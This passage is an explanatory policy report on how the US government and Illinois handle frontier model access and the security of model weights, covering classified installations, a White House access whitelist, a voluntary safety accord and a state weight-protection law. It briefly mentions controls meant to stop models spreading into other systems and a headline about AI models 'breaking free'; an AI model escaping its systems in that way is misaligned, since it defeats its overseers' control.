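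The government already has copies of some private models on its own secure machines. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude models on a system approved for Secret data. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

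These installations show that a frontier model can run behind an air gap if its users are there too. They don't protect the company's original copy, and each new copy is another that could be stolen from a site such as Los Alamos, which has lost track of classified files before.

### US policy in December 2026

The US government has done more to control who may use the best models than how companies guard them. It came closest to regulating the weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

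*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A "trusted partner" program gives chosen companies early access to the most advanced models, according to *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* (The Information). The administration also asked the two labs to hold back models from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026).

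These measures may reduce misuse of the models and incidents like the unauthorized use of Mythos. They don't protect the weights, because a company can sell to only ten approved customers and still store the file on a badly defended server.

Outsiders can't tell how much the government asks of the labs in private. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described safety measures that officials and companies were keeping secret, and lawmakers who called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework behind its access decisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system and points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers. The framework may contain rules on weight security, but outsiders can't check them.

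The commitments the government has announced mostly concern how models behave. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On December 3 they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to set up minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls should keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Reuters' summary does not mention theft of weights.

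Illinois more directly requires large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The requirement, in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies from January 1, 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A state can make companies spend more on security, but it has no intelligence service to warn them which foreign hackers are targeting them.
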